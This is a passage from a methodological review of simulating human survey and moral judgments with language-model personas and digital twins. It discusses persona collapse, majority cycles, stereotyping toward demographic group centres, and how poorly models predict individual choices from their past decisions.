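This loss of spread does not always show up in averages. On euthanasia, the simulated and human averages differed by less than 0.3 points, but the spread of the simulated answers was little more than a third of the human spread.

The acts whose ratings don't vary are the kind a researcher might put on a list of wrongs. If a persona rates both theft and bribery at 1, the ratings don't show which it would rank as worse, so a ranking built from them would consist largely of ties. A forced choice between two acts could still bring out differences, because answers can't cluster at the bottom of a scale. The loss of variance in ratings is therefore a reason to suspect that paired comparisons may also lack variety, but it doesn't measure how much they would vary.

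The connections between answers also differed from those among people. A persona's view of casual sex predicted its view of fornication far too well. Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two sets of answers are associated on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.40 among people, 0.57 for personas questioned in several prompts and 0.88 for those questioned in one.

### Asking for the whole distribution at once

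If a researcher wants only the share of people who give each answer, personas may be unnecessary. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) compares two ways of getting these shares from GPT-4o on 100 Pew Research Center public opinion questions. The first is to put each question to 100 demographic personas and pool the answers. The second is to use a single prompt with no persona and request the whole distribution as probabilities.

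They scored each result by its total variation distance from the human answers, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_c - q_c|$, where $p_c$ and $q_c$ are the shares of answers choosing option $c$ in the two distributions. This is the fraction of answers that would have to move to another option to make the distributions equal. Pooled personas scored 0.46 and the direct request scored 0.22. Even on the 25 questions where the direct request did worst, it was still closer to the human answers, scoring 0.34 against 0.49 for the personas.

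Jang and colleagues attribute the difference between persona and human populations to how models answer individual questions. When they repeated each question 50 times under the same persona, the model gave the same answer every time for 57% of the combinations of persona and question. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of runs. Training models to follow instructions seems to make the problem worse. In three families of open models, the versions with this training reproduced requested distributions less accurately than the versions trained only to predict text.

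Rigid answers are a fault when a persona consists of six demographic facts, because the many people who fit that description disagree. A hundred rigid personas could still match the public perfectly when pooled if the right number gave each answer, but they didn't (the distance was 0.46). Drawing the personas from the real respondents to each question didn't help (0.48). Taday Morocho and colleagues tested two smaller models on the World Values Survey and likewise found no clear overall gain from using persona descriptions, and often a loss.

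A direct request produces no individual respondents to test for transitivity, but it can still produce a majority cycle. A researcher could ask what share of people would judge harm worse than cheating, cheating worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than harm. If all three shares are above one half, they form a majority cycle. A sum above 2 would again imply that some members of the population have cyclic judgments, but the researcher could not identify them. Asking for the distribution of complete rankings would avoid that problem by ruling out individual cycles.

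For studies that need separate respondents, Jang and colleagues vary the wording, the position of the persona in the prompt and the order of the options. This reduced the distance to 0.36 and brought the gap between Democratic and Republican personas closer to the real one. The method is risky for a test of cycles, because a persona whose choice depends on the order of two wrongs will seem to choose at random when that order is randomized. The same variation that improves the pooled shares would therefore make individual respondents look inconsistent.

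### How much collapse a majority cycle survives

Collapse usually removes majority cycles, and it can do so long before the personas are all alike. Suppose a share *p* of people support one link of a cycle, such as "disloyalty is worse than harm". In the simulated panel, a share *s* of the personas collapses onto a typical ranking that rejects this link, and the others keep the human proportions. Support for the link drops to $(1-s)p$, so the cycle survives only if

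$$(1-s)\,p > \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s < 1 - \frac{1}{2p}.$$

In the crowd divided equally among HCD, CDH and DHC, each link in the cycle has two-thirds support. This is the strongest possible cycle, because consistent respondents can't give all three links more than two-thirds support. It disappears once a quarter of the panel has collapsed onto any one of the three rankings. If the link which that ranking rejects starts with only 55% support, a collapse of just over 9% is enough.

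Contraction can also create a majority cycle. Suppose people rank harm (H), cheating (C) and disloyalty (D) in five ways: 32% HCD, 24% CDH, 24% DHC, 10% HDC and 10% CHD. Harm beats cheating and cheating beats disloyalty, each by 66% to 34%, and harm beats disloyalty by 52% to 48%, so the majority ranking is HCD. If a model reproduces the three common rankings in the right proportions but loses the two rare ones, its panel has 40% HCD, 30% CDH and 30% DHC. Harm still beats cheating and cheating still beats disloyalty, but disloyalty now beats harm by 60% to 40%, which completes the cycle.

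Which of these outcomes is more likely depends on which rankings the personas collapse onto. A panel has no majority cycle if more than half its members share one ranking or if it splits into only two blocs. A false cycle therefore needs at least three blocs of fairly similar size. The studies of persona collapse found clumps but didn't count rankings, so they don't show which outcome a moral panel would have.

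### Correct frequencies with wrong combinations

A panel can match people's answers to each question taken separately even if its individual respondents don't resemble real people. Shuffling the answers among respondents, as in the control described earlier, produces such a panel. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that an existing score for correlations between questions can't detect the shuffling, because the score uses only group averages.

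If each persona compares the wrongs in pairs, incorrect combinations of answers can't affect the majority's verdicts, but they can change how many personas have cycles. A researcher might correctly find a majority cycle but wrongly attribute it to inconsistent individuals.

If the researcher asks for a rating of each wrong and derives the pairwise comparisons from the ratings, no persona can have a cycle. The majority's verdicts still can, depending on which ratings occur together in the same persona. The three dice described earlier give an example on a scale from 0 to 6. Every persona rates cheating at 3. Two-thirds rate disloyalty at 4 and the rest at 0. One-third rate cruelty to animals at 6 and the rest at 2.

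Whatever the combinations, disloyalty beats cheating by two to one, and cheating beats cruelty by two to one. Cruelty beats disloyalty for anyone who rates cruelty at 6 or disloyalty at 0. If *b* is the share of respondents who do both, the share who judge cruelty worse is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} - b.$$

| How the ratings combine | *b* | Cruelty judged worse than disloyalty | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
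| Those who dismiss disloyalty are the ones who condemn cruelty | 1/3 | 1/3 | disloyalty, cheating, cruelty |
| The two ratings are unrelated | 1/9 | 5/9 | cycle |
| Nobody does both | 0 | 2/3 | cycle |

Every frequency is the same in all three rows. If people resemble the first row, a panel that draws each rating independently has a cycle that the people don't have. If people resemble the last row, they do have a cycle, but it is missing from a panel that exaggerates the opposition between two camps, as in the first row.

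A persona panel can match the human majority verdicts without matching whole profiles. With direct comparisons, matching the share of respondents who choose each side of each pair is enough. With ratings, matching the joint distribution of ratings for each pair of wrongs is enough, and a Gaussian copula is designed to do roughly that. A panel could therefore have exactly the right majority verdicts despite a large respondent coverage gap. But estimating how many respondents have cycles also requires the panel to match how often answers to at least three comparisons occur together.

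The coverage gap could also be measured on paired choices. With seven wrongs, each respondent judges 21 pairs, and the distance between two respondents is the share of pairs on which they disagree. Independent draws would be a weak baseline because they ignore consistency between answers and so produce many cyclic respondents, which a human sample might lack. Whole rankings drawn from a mixture fitted to people would be a harder test. The comparison also needs far more people than the 28 who judged the same seven principles, since the 95th percentile of 28 distances depends on only the one or two most unusual participants.

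## Using a person's past decisions in place of a description

Researchers can give a language model a person's past decisions instead of a description of the person. With only a description, the model has to infer what the person would decide. Past decisions should make the simulation more faithful to the individual, but the gains so far have been small. Even a simulation that predicts someone's choices well can be inconsistent in cases where the person is consistent.

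### Twenty decisions about kidneys

*Who Gets the Kidney?* tested this with 132 people who had each made 40 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. The patients differed in age, number of dependent children and how much they drank before their diagnosis. Each person saw a different set of randomly generated pairs. The researchers put 20 of a person's decisions in the prompt, told the model to represent that person's values, and asked it to make the other 20 choices.

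For comparison, the researchers also ran the models without examples and fitted two ordinary machine-learning programs to the same 20 decisions from each person. The programs were a decision tree, which sorts cases by a short series of yes-or-no questions, and a small neural network. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, first for a choice between the patients only and then for a choice that also allowed a coin flip.

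| Predictor | No examples | 20 examples | Coin flip allowed, no examples | Coin flip allowed, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5 | 64.2 | 47.2 | 54.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2 | 64.1 | 51.6 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9 | 61.0 | 46.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2 | 58.0 | 44.5 | 47.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.3 | 57.5 | 45.9 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 57.2 | 47.5 | 44.5 |
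| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9 | 54.4 | 48.2 | 43.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5 | 51.0 | 40.6 | 42.8 |
| Decision tree | – | 76.6 | – | 71.1 |
| Neural network | – | 82.4 | – | 76.1 |

The eight language models averaged 58.6% on the plain choice without the examples and 58.4% with them. Each figure is based on 2,640 predictions, so a change of a point or two could be due to chance, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain and DeepSeek-V3's loss are probably real. The neural network's 82.4% shows that 20 decisions contain a lot of information that the language models didn't use.

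Most of that information is about people in general. In another experiment, the researchers pooled 30 decisions from each of the 132 people and fitted a single tree and a single network to all of them. These predicted the remaining decisions with 77.6% and 76.6% accuracy. General preferences are therefore enough to predict about 77% of decisions, and information about the individual adds perhaps six points, though this is a rough figure because the two experiments tested different decisions. The language models, at 58%, had missed even the common pattern. Four open models learned much of it through further training on the pooled decisions, which raised their accuracy from 54–58% to 69–77%.

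The models' own priorities may have interfered with their predictions. When the researchers asked about eight types of patient, both DeepSeek models favoured the younger patient whatever the patients' health and drinking habits, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People were more willing to trade one attribute against another. If a model keeps applying such a rule despite the examples, it will predict much the same choices for everyone.

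The set-up may also have hurt the predictions, because the conversation kept the model's earlier answers. By the last question, it contained 19 of the model's own predictions alongside the 20 real decisions. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may learn more from the same examples.

### What past choices contain

Suppose someone gives a kidney to a 55-year-old who doesn't drink instead of an 18-year-old who has two drinks a day. For this person, two drinks a day outweigh 37 years of age. A demographic description of the person wouldn't include how they weigh drinking against age.

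Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much different kinds of information help to predict a person's ratings. Their measure is the average gain in the log probability that a model gives to the person's actual answer *y* to question *x*:

$$I = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln p(y \mid x, \text{information about the person})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\ln p(y \mid x)\right]$$

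If information about a person raises the probability a model assigns to their actual rating from 0.50 to 0.60 every time, the gain is ln(0.60/0.50), or 0.18. Past ratings generally helped most, followed by value profiles, which are short accounts of a person's values that a language model writes after reading the ratings. The best profiles kept over 70% of the usable information in the ratings. Demographics added little, except in a survey of political opinions. The data on moral judgements included no demographics, so their low value for predicting those judgements is inferred from other subjects.

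Past answers helped in this study partly because Sorensen and colleagues had trained the predicting model on other people's ratings, which taught it how to use such examples. The kidney models had no such training and used only the prompt.

Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into a few types according to their values. Just two types kept more than half of the usable information on political opinions, but types worked much less well for moral judgements. Either the method missed the right types or people's moral views don't fall into a few types. Someone who builds a panel by writing eight moral characters may therefore leave out much of what distinguishes real people from one another.

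When a prompt already describes someone's values, demographics seem to add almost nothing. In *ExpertIVS* (2026), simulated people retook the World Values Survey with written accounts of their values in the prompt. Removing their demographics lowered accuracy only from 90.78% to 90.54%. This test is easy because the accounts give direct evidence about the values being tested. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) used a harder test, building simulated Turkish respondents from five values and testing them on ten other attitudes. Pooled answers were about three percentage points closer to the human ones when the values were included than with demographics alone.

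A description of a person's values can also leave out whatever decides their answer to a particular question. When Özkan left party preference out of the descriptions, supporters of two ideologically opposed parties looked almost identical in their values. The simulated voters gave the largest party 88.0% of the vote, compared with 42.6% in the real election.

### Profiles that pull people towards their group

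A demographic profile can improve predictions while making people more alike. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, gave seven models 55 questions from the World Values Survey and asked them to answer for 1,000 real respondents. For each person *i*, let $h_i$ be the person's own answers, $m_i$ the model's, and $c_g$ the centre of the person's demographic group, which is the group's median answer to each question. The homogenization rate is the share of people for whom

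$$\lVert m_i - c_g \rVert < \lVert h_i - c_g \rVert,$$

meaning that the simulation is closer to the group's centre than the person is. The table shows this rate when the model had a demographic profile and when it had a conversation with a simulated user instead. It also gives the average correlation between the model's 55 answers and the person's.

| Model | Rate, profile | Rate, conversation | Correlation, no information | Correlation, profile |
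|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83% | 72% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.1 | 81% | 32% | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 47% | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B | 67% | 52% | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55% | 44% | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 20% | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Zhong and colleagues replaced each person's simulation with another member of the same group and estimated that this member was nearer the group's centre than the person about 50% of the time. This is expected by symmetry, since either of two people drawn at random from a group is equally likely to be nearer its centre. So 50% is the right target for a simulation that should look like another member of the group.

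The best guesses about particular people vary less than those people's actual answers, so matching the human variation is the wrong target for such guesses. If a researcher knows only someone's age, education and occupation, the guess with the smallest expected error is close to the group's average. More generally, if the predictions with the least squared error correlate with people's answers at *r*, the standard deviation of the predictions is *r* times that of the answers. At *r* = 0.5, the predictions vary half as much as the answers. A high homogenization rate can therefore result from minimizing expected error as well as from stereotyping.

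Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times to check that the models were responding to each person's own group. In five of the seven models, the real labels gave a significantly higher rate than the shuffled ones for all six demographic attributes, so those models were not just moving everyone towards one common centre.

A low rate doesn't prove that a model's answers reflect the individual either. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate, but its answers matched people's slightly less well with a profile than without one. The conversations lowered every model's rate, but GPT-5.1's answers then correlated with people's at 0.54 to 0.57, below the 0.58 it reached with no information. An OpenAI model played the user in these conversations using the same demographic profiles, so they added no information about the real person's values. In a smaller test with 80 real conversations, the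 pull towards the centre weakened in three of four models.

Training on real people's answers may not remove a model's stereotypes. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) reports a study in which people and two small models interpreted abstract art and inkblots. People's own interpretations barely differed by group. When asked how groups such as Republicans and Democrats would respond, the models gave sharply different answers for each group, and still did after training on the participants' answers.

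### Twins built from 500 answers

A digital twin is a language model that answers as one real person, using extensive information about that person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report the largest test so far in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built twins of people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Each twin was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prompted with all of one person's answers, about 128,000 characters. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new preregistered studies on subjects such as privacy, politics and hiring algorithms. 1,784 people took part, many in several studies, and their twins answered the same questions. Peng and colleagues compared each person's answers with their twin's, covering 164 outcomes across the studies.

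They scored accuracy as one minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. They also calculated the correlation between twins and humans across participants for each outcome.

| What the prompt contained | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

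The 500 answers hardly improved the twins' accuracy, but they did help distinguish one person from another. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. If their twins both answer 3, each is wrong by one point. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still wrong by one point, but their answers put the two people in the right order.

The twins varied less than people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Some narrowing is expected with correlations near 0.2, since the best possible guesses would have only a fifth of the human spread. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and other temperatures, but the highest average correlation was 0.232.

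Earlier reports of successful twins often used an easier test, correlating one person's answers with the twin's across many questions. This correlation can be high because nearly everyone rates some items above others. In Zhong and colleagues' study, models given no information about the person reached correlations of 0.34 to 0.60.

Organising the 500 answers better helps a little. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, rewrote the records of 100 of these people as three profiles, covering their background, how they make decisions and what they value. This raised the accuracy of two small OpenAI models by about 1.2 percentage points compared with using the raw answers. Most of the gain came from the profile of what people value and appeared on questions about buying products. That profile included the person's earlier answers about what they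 would pay, so the most useful evidence was similar to the question being asked.

### Three kinds of resemblance

Predicting a person's next answer, reproducing the person's inconsistency and reproducing differences between people are separate goals, and they can conflict. If a person judges cheating worse than disloyalty 80% of the time, a simulation that always gives that answer will be right 80% of the time. A simulation that gives it 80% of the time, but varies independently of the person, will match only 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the answers. A simulation can therefore be more accurate by being more consistent than the person.

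Suppose that 80% of people always judge cheating worse and 20% always judge disloyalty worse. A simulation that answers "cheating" for everyone is right 80% of the time, but it removes every difference between people. A simulated panel that splits 80–20 but assigns the answers to the wrong people reproduces the overall disagreement while mispredicting individuals.

A model can hesitate as often as a person does, but over different cases. When the kidney choices included a coin flip, the further-trained models used it often. But more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a decision, and in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped, the models did not.

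Twins may also be more consistent than the people they simulate. Peng and colleagues' twins tended to choose textbook-rational answers and didn't reproduce the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior third option makes people favour the option it resembles. A twin like this could have a consistent moral ranking even if the person it simulates doesn't.

### Eight right out of ten, with three cycles

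Suppose a person ranks five wrongs as ABCDE, from worst to least bad, and judges all ten pairs accordingly. Two simulations each match the person's judgments on eight pairs.

| Simulation | Pairs it reverses | Accuracy | Cycles of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A and B, D and E | 80% | none |
| Second | A and C, C and E | 80% | ABC, CDE and ACE |

The first simulation ranks the five wrongs in its own order, BACED. The second judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, and has two more cycles like this. Coin tosses would average 2.5 cycles among five wrongs, so by this count the second simulation is less coherent than chance, although it predicts the person's choices far better.

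Conversely, if the person's choices contain those three cycles, a simulation that ranks the wrongs in the order ABCDE is still 80% accurate but reproduces none of the cycles.

If a simulation mispredicts 20% of the pairs, the earlier formula for random slips gives an average of 5.6 cyclic sets of three among seven wrongs, even if the person is perfectly transitive. The simulation would need about 97% accuracy to bring that average down to one. Most simulations can't get that close because people's own answers change too much between sessions.

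The kidney test can't show whether any of its predictors made cyclic choices. Each person judged 40 random pairs, which would rarely include all three pairings of the same three patients. The neural network predicted best, but its design doesn't force its choices to fit a ranking. A program that scored each patient separately would avoid cycles, even if it predicted less well.

### What a direct test would need

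A direct test needs repeated pairwise moral choices from the same people and from their simulations. For example, each person could judge all 21 pairs of seven wrongs five times in one session and five times in a second session a week later, or 210 choices in all. The simulation would judge the same pairs with the two wrongs in both orders, and each question would start a new conversation.

The examples in the prompt should come from other stories. If they included the person's choices of A over B and B over C, the model could deduce A over C without learning anything about the person's values.

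The researcher could then compare the simulation's accuracy with how well the person's first session predicts the second. To compare coherence, the researcher would count cycles in equal numbers of answers from the simulation and the person, and check whether both answer inconsistently on the same pairs. To test for real individual differences, the researcher would check whether each simulation resembles the person it is based on more than the other participants.

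Part of the human data already exists. *Who Gets the Kidney?* used choices from 289 people who had each judged all 28 pairs of eight patient types, so anyone with the individual records could count each person's cycles. But this would be a weak test. The patients were young or old, light or heavy drinkers, and healthy or recovering from cancer. In 19 of the 28 pairs, one patient is at least as well placed on all three attributes, so only nine pairs involve a real trade-off. Each person also seems to have judged each pair only once.

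As a control, a researcher could give the model 20 decisions from one of the 132 people and ask it to predict another person's choices, which would require no new human data. If accuracy stayed the same, the model would have learned nothing about the individual from the examples.
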